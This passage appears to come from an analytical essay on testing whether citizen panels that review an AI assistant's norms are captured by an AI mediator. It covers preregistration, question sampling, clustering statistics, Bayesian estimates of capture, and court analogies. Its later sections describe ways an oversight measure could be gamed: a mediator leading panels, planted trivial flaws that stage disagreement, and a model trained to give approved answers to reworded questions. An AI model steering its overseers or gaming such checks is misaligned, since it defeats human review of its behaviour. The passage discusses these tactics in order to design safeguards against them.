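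Registration without a journal's commitment seems to do less. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and found almost the same share of positive results, 69% and 68%. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in economics. It found no sign that registration alone reduced p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. Trials that also registered a detailed analysis plan showed less p-hacking. However, only 44 of the 83 registered articles had such a plan, and the plan itself may not be the cause, because careful researchers may be more likely to write one.

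Parapsychology is an unusual comparison because most scientists think it has no real effects to find. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, report significant results in 16% of registered studies and 46.6% of unregistered ones. If most scientists are right, registration removed many false positives but not all.

These findings transfer only partly to panels, because a company that tests its own mediator would usually prefer to find no influence. The sample sizes in the psychology comparison are more relevant to that preference. Van den Akker and colleagues found that 55% of the registered studies, but only 23% of the unregistered ones, based their sample size on a power analysis, which calculates how likely a study is to detect an effect of a given size. The median sample size was 216 participants for registered studies and 116 for unregistered ones.

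Researchers also depart from their plans without saying so. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 early registered studies in a leading psychology journal. Two followed their plan completely, one disclosed every change, and 24 had at least one undisclosed change. Undisclosed changes were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding data (12). Some changes may have been harmless, but readers can't judge changes they don't know about. In *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, 23 of 101 trials had changed their main outcome since registration, and none of the 23 articles mentioned it.

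It is hard to show that a study departed from a vague plan. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 registered sports-science papers that stated a hypothesis. In 69% of them, the registration contained a different hypothesis or none.

Reminders may not help much. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) mentions a trial in which researchers sent medical journals' peer reviewers information about each study's registration, with no detectable benefit. The organisers of a panel should therefore pay a named outsider to compare the final report with the plan, line by line. They also need a commitment to publish. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes a search that found 385 registered studies of brain activity but only 92 published papers. Some of the others may still be published, but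 a company could also choose not to publish an embarrassing result. Submitting the test as a registered report would take that choice away from the company, unless it withdrew.

### Who chooses the questions

The developer shouldn't choose the questions alone, because it knows better than anyone else where its model is likely to meet objections. It could leave out the questions likely to draw them, or include a few minor ones on which the panel could contradict the model harmlessly and so look independent. Even honest staff may not think to ask about a practice that everyone in the company takes for granted. But the developer also knows best what users request, so excluding it would make the questions less realistic.

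A reasonable compromise is to build a pool of perhaps 300 questions, a third each from the developer, outside critics and members of the public. Someone independent then sorts the pool into three types and draws questions from each at random.

- Contested questions are those on which an ordinary opinion poll divides people fairly evenly. A mediator has the most room to change the result here.
- Easy questions have an answer that nearly everyone accepts. They reveal little about influence, but an odd answer can expose careless participants or a faulty scoring rule.
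- Company-sensitive questions have an answer that would cost the company money or embarrass it. For example, should the assistant recommend a competitor's product when it suits the user better? Should it encourage a lonely user to log off? Outsiders should decide which questions belong here, and this type takes priority if a question fits two.

A sensible mix for a 40-question test would be 20 contested questions, 12 sensitive ones and 8 easy ones. The organisers need to include the mix in the plan because it can determine the result. Suppose the panel contradicts the model on 30% of contested questions, 10% of sensitive ones and no easy ones. The expected divergence rate is then 18%. With 8 contested, 8 sensitive and 24 easy questions, the expected rate for the same panel would be 8%. The organisers should therefore report the rate for each type of question as well as the overall rate.

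The person who draws the questions should also draw spares, in a fixed order. If the model has no stable position on a question, the next spare of the same type replaces it, so nobody has to decide which question to drop.

### When contradictions are rare

A panel may finish without contradicting the model at all. Suppose this happens on 30 independent questions. If the true contradiction rate is p, meaning the share of the whole pool on which such a panel would contradict the model, the probability of seeing no contradictions is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

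p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

So the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9.5%. The rule of three, a shortcut, approximates this limit as 3 divided by the number of cases, which gives 3/30, or 10%.

Drug-safety researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding none doesn't prove a drug is harmless, and recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked. For a panel, thoroughness depends mostly on whether the scoring rule counts conditions as well as outright objections.

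*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If the panel never contradicts the model on the 12 company-sensitive questions, the exact upper limit for that type is about 22%, which is weak reassurance on the questions where the company has most to gain from a compliant panel.

Organisers can also work backwards to find how many questions they need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one contradiction. This is the smallest n for which (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05.

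| True contradiction rate | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

A panel that meets for one weekend could perhaps vote on 59 questions, though it couldn't discuss them all properly. It could hardly get through 299, so a single panel can't distinguish a contradiction rate of 1% from zero.

### Panel members and related questions are not independent

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but five questions about role-play with the bereaved would overlap a great deal. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect in tests of language models. In a test of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error was 1.88 times as large once the analysis allowed for the overlap, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones (2,500/1.88²). In a reading test with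 several questions on each passage, the standard error was about three times as large.

Statisticians describe the overlap with the intracluster correlation, ρ, which is the share of all the variation that lies between clusters instead of within them. If each cluster has m cases, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent cases. Suppose the 30 questions fall into six topics of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between questions on the same topic. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 30 questions are equivalent to about 14 independent ones. If the test finds no contradictions, the upper limit on the true rate is then about 20% instead of 9.5%. Drawing questions from many topics would reduce this loss.

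Members of a panel also form a cluster, because they hear the same arguments. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) linked transcripts and surveys from 116 deliberating groups with 617 members. The support that members expressed in discussion strongly predicted how their group's opinion later shifted. Ignoring this clustering can change a study's conclusion. *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments* (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Mendelberg and others in which groups of five discussed how to redistribute income. Accounting for the groups made the standard error of one estimate 23% larger, and one of the effects was significant under some methods but not others.

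Larger panels make the problem worse. Suppose 600 people take part and the correlation within panels is 0.05. In groups of five, the design effect is 1.2, so the participants count as much as 500 independent people. In panels of sixty, the design effect is 3.95, and they are equivalent to only about 152. Even if the ten panels were made larger, they could never be equivalent to more than 10/0.05 = 200 independent people. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* advises that the number of clusters usually matters more than their size. *Deliberative Distortions?*, which uses data from 21 deliberative polls, looks at patterns across many groups because any single group may become more extreme, or more alike, whatever its discussion was like.

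The same arithmetic determines the size of the experiment in which organisers change the mediator's position. With 60 panels in each arm and one question, they would miss a true influence of 15 percentage points about 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 160 panels in each arm, or 1,600 people in total with five per panel.

Giving each group several questions reduces the number of people needed. Suppose 120 groups each discuss four of the 40 questions, with the mediator's side drawn at random for each question. Every question then goes to 12 groups, six with the mediator on each side, and the experiment produces 480 group decisions. If decisions by the same group have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.3, and the 480 decisions carry as much information as about 369 independent ones. That exceeds the 320 required and takes only 600 people.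 The estimate is conservative, because a group that tends to say yes will usually do so whichever side the mediator is on, and much of that tendency cancels out when the two sides are compared. The 95% interval for the mediator's influence would extend about 10 points either way.

Organisers should recruit more people than they need. Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people for their study of the pre-discussion chatbot, but only 1,173 were in groups where every member finished, a loss of about a fifth.

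### Norms that nobody foresaw

Fixing the questions early prevents the panel from raising something the organisers missed. But if the panel chooses its own topics, the organisers have no prior positions to compare with its conclusions.

An assembly that meets over several weekends can avoid both problems. Vaccaro's template allows researchers to register in stages if they fix the rules for later stages at the start. The panel could choose its topics on the first weekend, before seeing the organisers' questions. The organisers would then record the model's positions on those topics and register them before the panel reaches its conclusions.

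Some norms will still come as a surprise. A panel might decide, for instance, that an assistant playing a dead father must never ask the user for money. For these, the organisers can register a coding rule without knowing what it will apply to:

1. Include any norm that at least two-thirds of the panel endorses and that tells the assistant what to do in a recognisable situation.
2. Give the norm's exact wording to someone who has no connection with the company and has not seen the model's answers. That person writes a yes-or-no question and five realistic requests from it, following the same template as for the original questions.
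3. Put the requests to the same version of the model, under the same system prompt and with the same threshold for a firm position.
4. Ask two blind coders whether the norm contradicts the model's position, using the same test as for stricter and looser norms.
5. Report every such norm in a separate count, including those on which the model has no position.

The panel chose these topics itself, perhaps because they annoyed people, so they aren't a random sample and their count stays separate. The company has to keep the old version of the model running until scoring is complete. Vaccaro notes that a model's behaviour may change even when its version name doesn't, so the organisers should repeat ten of the original questions to check that the answers are still the same.

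### A model registration

For the running example, the organisers could register the following plan.

| Item | What the organisers commit to |
|---|---|
| Models | The exact version, settings and full prompts of the assistant, the mediator and any AI coder, with a list of the prompts and models they tried in pilots |
| Prior positions | Fifty replies per question, with a position only if 80% fall on one side and no wording reverses the result. Behaviour supplies the main position |
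| Forecasts | A probability for each question from the model and from 20 people who have not seen its positions |
| Questions | 20 contested, 8 easy and 12 company-sensitive questions, drawn at random from a pool of 300, with spares in a fixed order |
| Arms | 120 groups of five with an AI mediator whose side varies at random by question, 60 groups of five with human facilitators, and one panel of sixty with the mediator as the company intends to use it |
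| Decisions | Each small group discusses four questions and decides by private majority vote. The panel of sixty votes on all 40 |
| Coding rule | Opposite answers count as contradictions. Stricter and looser answers go into a second, wider rate |
| Coders | Two people from outside the company, who see neither the model's answers nor the arm. A third settles disagreements |
| Main measure | Mediator influence across the 480 decisions, with an interval that allows for clustering by group |
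| Other measures | The large panel's divergence rate, excess agreement in cases where the mediator took the model's own side, and the accuracy of the forecasts, each by type of question |
| Failure | The 95% interval for influence excludes zero |
| Pass | The interval includes zero and lies entirely between −15 and +15 points. Any other result is inconclusive |
| Stopping | Data collection ends when 180 small groups and the large panel have finished. Replacements fill incomplete groups, and nobody analyses results before then |
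| Changes | A public, dated log gives the reason for every departure from the plan |

With an interval of 10 points either way, an estimated influence above 10 points would fail and one below 5 points would pass. Registering both a pass rule and a failure rule prevents the company from presenting an inconclusive result as a pass. The 15-point limit is a judgement about how much influence is tolerable, and the company's critics should have a say in it.

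Claesen and colleagues required a usable plan to be permanent, read-only, time-stamped, public and held by a third party. A public registry can hold most of the plan for this test, but the positions and forecasts must stay secret until the panel has finished so that participants can't look them up. The organisers can leave the file containing them with a university that has no contract with the company, and publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code computed from its contents. If anyone changes even one character of the file, its hash will no longer match the published one.

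A company could still rehearse the whole test in private and register only a version that produced the result it wanted. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template are asked to disclose their pilots, which makes concealment riskier but can't stop someone who is willing to lie. The university can make rehearsal less useful by drawing the 40 questions itself and recording the model's answers on the same day, after the company has committed to a model version and every prompt.

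## What persistent agreement shows and does not show

Registering a test in advance makes it harder to adjust the result, but a result nobody has adjusted can still be hard to interpret. Suppose a company's panel discusses 20 questions over two years, with the company's assistant as mediator, and agrees with the assistant on all 20. Critics conclude that the assistant steered the panel toward its own answers, while the company concludes that it has built a good assistant. Both explanations fit the record, as do several others.

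### Five explanations of the same record

If the panel always agrees with the assistant, the mediator may have led it to the assistant's position, which is capture. The panel and the assistant may also have reached the same answers for the same reasons. For example, anyone who realises that a misleading reference could put a dangerous nurse back on a ward has good grounds to oppose the reference, with or without a mediator. The assistant may also have learned its views from the same public that the panel comes from, because developers train models on what people write and prefer. The questions may have been so easy that almost anyone would have agreed on the answers. Or the developer may have predicted the panel's objections and corrected the assistant before the panel met.

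| Explanation | Would human-only panels agree with the assistant as often? | Would the panel follow a mediator that took the opposite side? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture by the mediator | No | Yes | The same kind of question with the mediator's position reversed |
| Good reasons persuaded both | Usually | Rarely | Human-only panels polled before and after they hear the reasons |
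| The assistant learned the same public's views | Yes | Rarely | Panels from a public that wrote little of the training text |
| Easy questions | Yes | Rarely | The agreement rate on contested questions alone |
| The developer corrected the assistant first | Yes | Rarely | An earlier version's answers to the same questions |

Reversing the mediator's position is the best way to detect capture, because a mediator can also produce excess agreement by raising a good argument that people would otherwise miss. The organisers can check for this by adding the argument to the briefing for further human-only panels. If those panels also reach the assistant's conclusion, the argument alone was enough to persuade people.

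The organisers can distinguish good reasons from shared views by looking at when the human-only panels came to agree with the assistant. If members disagreed in the opening poll and moved to the assistant's position after hearing the arguments, the arguments probably persuaded them. If most members held that position from the start, they and the assistant probably shared an opinion that was already common. Comparing panels from different countries would also help. If American panels agree with the assistant on 95% of the questions and Indian panels on 70%, the assistant has probably learned views that are more common in America. Equal agreement in both countries would be harder to interpret, since people in both may have picked up the assistant's views by using it.

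A developer's corrections do not appear in the panel's record. To find them, the organisers would have to put the 20 questions to the version of the assistant from before the company announced the panel. If that version's answers differ from the panel's on five questions, the prospect of a review may have improved the assistant. But companies change their models for many reasons, so the organisers would also need internal records showing that the panel prompted the changes.

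Several of these explanations can be true at once. The panel might have agreed on eight questions because they were easy and on three because the mediator was persuasive, so it makes sense to examine each question separately.

### The probability of capture after 20 agreements

The 20 agreements are some evidence of capture, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose that a captured panel always agrees with the model, and that a free panel would contradict it on a share f of questions. A free panel then has a probability of (1 − f)²⁰ of agreeing 20 times in a row. Someone who began by thinking capture as likely as not should now give it a probability of

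1 / (1 + (1 − f)²⁰).

If f is 10%, a free panel would produce such a record about 12% of the time, so the probability of capture is 1/1.12, or 89%. If f is 2%, a free panel would produce it 67% of the time, so the probability of capture is 60%.

| How often a free panel would contradict the model | Probability of capture, starting from 50% | Probability of capture, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
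| 22.5% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 89% | 48% |
| 5% | 74% | 24% |
| 2% | 60% | 14% |
| 0% | 50% | 10% |

The first row uses the rate at which the human-only panel contradicted the model in the running example (9 questions out of 40).

The table shows that as a model improves, an honest panel has reason to object less often, so its record looks more like that of a captured panel. If a free panel would contradict the model on 2% of questions, it would take about 104 agreements in a row to raise the probability of capture to 89%. Similarly, if the divergence rate falls over several years, the model may have improved, or the mediator may have become better at leading people.

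The human-only rate therefore determines how strongly the agreement indicates capture, so organisers need to measure it well. Suppose one human-only panel contradicts the model on 2 of the 20 questions. The estimate of f is then 10%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 32%. Across that range, the probability of capture runs from 56% to more than 99.9%, so a single human-only panel does little to settle whether capture has occurred.

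The calculation also assumes that the 20 questions are independent. If they fall into four topics of five questions each, with the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, they are equivalent to only about nine independent questions. The probability of capture then drops from 89% to roughly 72%.

Real panels are also less predictable than the imagined copyist. Suppose a captured panel contradicts the model on 1% of questions by accident. After 20 agreements, the probability of capture is 87% if f is 10%, and 55% if f is 2%. If the panel instead contradicts the model once in the 20 questions, the probability is about 38% in both cases. A company that wants its panel to look independent therefore has a reason to arrange a contradiction.

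Reversing the mediator's position is most informative when the model is good. Suppose f is 2%, so that capture is 60% likely after 20 agreements, and on the next question the organisers have the mediator argue against the model's usual position. A free panel that ignored the mediator would accept the reversed position only 2% of the time, while a captured panel nearly always would. If the panel accepts it, the probability of capture rises to about 99%, or to 88% if free panels are open to persuasion and would accept it 20% of the time. If the panel rejects it, the panel is almost certainly not captured. One such question can provide more evidence than dozens of further agreements.

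### Evidence that models and panels draw on the same views

Some evidence supports the idea that models and panels agree because both draw on the same opinions and arguments. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the effect of talking to a chatbot with the effect of taking part in a deliberative poll. It used 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, climate and energy, and chatbot design, taken from four polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held between 2019 and 2023. One proposal was that the government should give every adult $1,000 a month, and another was that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if users know about it.

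The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models, all from different companies. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, usually for about ten minutes. The rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic before and after the conversation.

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change of opinion after the chatbot conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively associated for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01). The people who talked about travel showed no such link (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), so just using a chatbot or answering the questions twice doesn't seem to explain the association. But the travel group was only a third as large as the discussion group, which makes its averages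 noisier and a real link harder to detect.

The polls took place before these chatbots came out, so the chatbots can't have changed the poll participants' opinions. The simplest explanation is that the poll participants and the chatbot users heard similar facts and arguments and responded in similar ways. The six models also had much the same effect on people's opinions, as one would expect if they had learned from similar text. But their training data may have included the polls' briefing material or results, in which case the models could have been repeating arguments from the polls.

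The match was also incomplete. In the original polls, participants' opinions became less spread out, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale. After the chatbot conversations, opinions became slightly more spread out, and the party gap did not change detectably. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, whereas other people are more willing to disagree, but the study didn't test this. The difference in spread can matter to a panel even when the averages are similar, because a norm that needs a two-thirds majority may fail if opinions stay far apart.

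*DeliberationBench* cannot provide a divergence rate, because the researchers measured how people's opinions changed but did not record the models' positions. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 30% to 40%, both in a poll and after chatbot conversations. The two changes match, but a panel with 40% support would still reject the proposal, while the model might favour it. People also talked to the chatbots one-on-one, so the study doesn't show how a mediator affects a group. The results make shared views a more plausible explanation of agreement, but they can't show whether any particular panel is free of capture.

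### Courts that rarely rule against the government

Rulings against the government are a similarly ambiguous sign of a court's independence. Cameron (2002), in *Judicial Independence*, considers a judge and two other actors, such as a president and a legislature, who each want one of two outcomes. If all three want the same outcome and it happens, an observer learns very little about who had the power to bring it about. If the president wants a different outcome and loses, the president evidently lacked power, but the legislature may have controlled the judge, the judge may have influenced the legislature, or the judge may have decided alone. To distinguish these possibilities, the observer has to wait for a case in which the judge and the legislature disagree. Similarly, if a panel has agreed with its mediator 20 times, those cases reveal very little about which of them determined the outcome.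 Cameron proposes finding cases where one actor's preference changes while the others' stay the same, and checking whether the outcome changes with it. Unlike researchers who study courts, organisers of panels can create such cases themselves by changing the mediator's position.

*What Is Judicial Independence?* compares one kind of apparently free court to a dog on an invisible leash. If politicians have never cared enough to pressure the judges, nobody knows how much control the politicians have, including the politicians and the judges. A mediator that has always sided with the panel may have the same kind of untested power over it.

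#### Which disputes reach a decision

The record also depends on which cases come before the court. In 1984 the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. As Klerman and Lee explain in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, each side estimates how strong the case is, with some error, and the two sides settle unless they disagree enough about the likely result to make a trial worth its cost. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case is exactly on the line between winning and losing, and the defendant thinks it is one standard error weaker. They put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and 16% respectively, so they may well go to trial. If the plaintiff thinks the case is two standard errors below the line and the defendant thinks it is three, they put that chance at about 2% and 0.1%, and they will almost certainly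 settle.

Trials therefore consist mostly of close cases. Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of them whatever the law was, if both sides had equal stakes. They inferred that nothing about the law or the judges can be learned from the win rate. Klerman and Lee find strong evidence that trials are an unrepresentative sample, but only modest evidence for the 50% prediction. They also conclude that Priest and Klein's inference is probably wrong, because selection distorts the win rate without removing all the information in it.

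The mix of contested and easy questions can distort a panel's divergence rate in the same way, and so can a developer that corrects every obvious fault beforehand. But if the organisers choose questions by the same method every year, a large change in the rate is still worth investigating.

#### What the surveillance court's figures count

A record of near-constant agreement can depend heavily on when the counting begins. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court denied only about one request in 3,000 over more than three decades. But Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, explained in two letters to senators that the official approval rate covers only final applications. The government normally submits a draft at least a week earlier. A lawyer on the court's staff reviews it and often telephones the government with questions, and the judge then indicates whether the application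 is likely to succeed. The government can add information, narrow the request or drop it, and the official count excludes applications dropped at this stage.

Walton reported that 24.4% of the matters submitted between July and September 2013 changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. The court modified only about 2% of final applications for electronic surveillance that year. The higher figure includes cases in which the government changed only the information it had supplied, so it doesn't mean the judges cut back a quarter of the requests. Walton also warned that it can be a "judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

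People drew opposite conclusions from the same letter. In *FISA Court* (2013), from her office, Senator Dianne Feinstein treated the figure as clear proof that the court was not a rubber stamp. Law professor Stephen Vladeck, whom CIO quotes, called the number "practically useless" without more detail about the court's objections. KBIA (2013) pointed out that the letter could also suggest that the court works very closely with the government, because its staff sometimes met government lawyers two or three times a week. Vladeck's objection seems the strongest, because a request for a missing date and a refusal to let agents search a house could each count as one change.

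The official statistics now include drafts as well. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gives both counts for 2025:

| What the count covers | Applications | Changed or at least partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Final applications that included electronic surveillance | 250 | 8 (3%) |
| Proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches | 257 | 100 (39%) |

Of the 100, the court modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full. The two rows don't cover exactly the same applications, but that can explain very little of a gap this large. Someone who saw only the first row would probably think the court almost never objects.

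Even the better count does not settle the main question. In 2024, the court changed or partly refused about 26% of applications of the same kinds, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The rise to 39% could mean that the judges became stricter or that the government's drafts became worse.

For a panel, the equivalent of a draft is the assistant as it was before the company began preparing for the review. The company could deposit that version's answers with the organisers and then log every change it makes before the panel meets. The organisers would report how many answers the company changed and how many the panel contradicted. This would give the company credit for correcting its own mistakes, but the company could also plant errors in the first version to get credit for correcting them.

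### When the divergence rate becomes a target

Hewitt and colleagues warn developers against training models to score well on *DeliberationBench*, since a model could match the results of deliberation in very different ways. The same warning applies to the divergence rate, which can be useful as long as nobody gains from changing it. Developers would gain from changing it if a regulator, frustrated by compliant panels, required every developer's panel to contradict its model on at least 10% of 40 questions.

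This rule would penalize the developers of the best models. If a free panel would contradict a good model on only 2% of questions, it would reach the required four contradictions less than 1% of the time, and the developer's easiest way to comply would be to make the model worse.

#### Staged disagreement

The developer could raise the divergence rate without making the model much worse. It could give the assistant four harmless flaws for the panel to object to, such as ending every email with three exclamation marks. If the panel objected to all four but copied the mediator on the other 36 questions, the divergence rate would still be 10%. The developer could then fix the flaws and advertise its willingness to listen.

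The registered plan already makes this harder, because an outsider draws the questions at random and the organisers report the rate on company-sensitive questions separately. Hewitt and colleagues suggest paying special attention when a model diverges from a deliberative poll in a way that benefits its developer. But the company can guess roughly what members of the public will ask, and it could plant mild faults across a whole subject. It may also have a say in choosing who decides which contradictions are trivial.

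Regulators could instead limit excess agreement, meaning how much more often mediated panels agree with the AI than human-only panels do. A planted fault should increase contradictions as much in human-only panels as in mediated ones, so the difference between them would stay nearly the same. This protection works only if the human-only panels are large and numerous enough to give a reliable rate, which makes it much more expensive than counting one panel's objections.

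#### Mediators that argue against the model

A developer could also produce contradictions through the mediator. Suppose the mediator argues against the governed model on 10 of the 40 questions and the panel copies the mediator every time. The panel's divergence rate is then 25%, higher than the 15% in the running example, even though its members made no judgments of their own. A mediator that defended the model as irritatingly as possible might get the same result from people who react like the imagined contrarian.

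The limit on excess agreement would not detect this. The human-only panel in the running example contradicted the model on 22.5% of the questions, so the excess would be −2.5 points, which looks harmless. The test with reversed positions would show that the panel follows the mediator whichever side the mediator takes. That test might miss the irritating mediator if as many participants follow the mediator as react against it, so the organisers should also examine influence separately for each type of participant.

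They also have to make sure the company uses the same mediator in the test and in the real panel. An outside body could run both from a sealed copy of the mediator and its instructions. That would protect the comparison, but the result would no longer apply once the company updated the mediator, and companies update their models often.

#### Contradictions that change nothing

Even an independent panel may have no effect. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton (2012), in *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence*, distinguish a judge's autonomy, meaning that the rulings reflect the judge's sincere views, from influence, meaning that others carry out the rulings. A judge can have autonomy without influence, and so can a panel if the company publishes the panel's objections but leaves the model unchanged, as OpenAI did with participants' objections to its ban on targeted political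 content.

A company can also keep objections out of sight. *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* (Starks, 2026) reports that in October 2026 two senators pressed the US government to release an overdue surveillance court opinion on Section 702, which allows agencies to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. EPIC, a privacy organisation suing for the opinion, refers to "major compliance problems" and says the court's order is the only legal document allowing the programme to continue. If EPIC is right, the court objected and approved in the same case. A count of refusals would miss the objection, and the public can't read it.

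The obvious safeguard is to require a public reply to every contradiction within, say, 90 days. The organisers can then reword the panel's questions, put them to the model again six months later, and report how many of its positions have changed. The rewording is necessary because a developer could train the model to give the approved answer to the original question without otherwise changing its behaviour.

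The share of contradictions that the company acts on would soon become a target too. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton point out that a court can get very high compliance by never asking the government to do anything it wouldn't do anyway. A panel that wants to look influential could likewise make only requests that don't burden the company. A company also shouldn't accept every contradiction, because the panel may have overlooked something important. Requiring a reasoned reply is safer than requiring obedience, but it makes evasion easier, and someone outside the company has to judge whether the reasons are good.

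The company's power to end the arrangement may be harder to control than any of these tactics. Cameron observes that legislatures tend to allow courts independence only while the judges' views are close to their own. A company that pays for its own panel can do the same by renewing a panel that agrees with it and quietly dropping one that doesn't. The surviving panels would then have long records of agreement even if no mediator had ever influenced them. Funding a panel for five years in advance, through a body the company doesn't control, would remove much of this pressure, though the company would still decide whether to pay for a sixth year.
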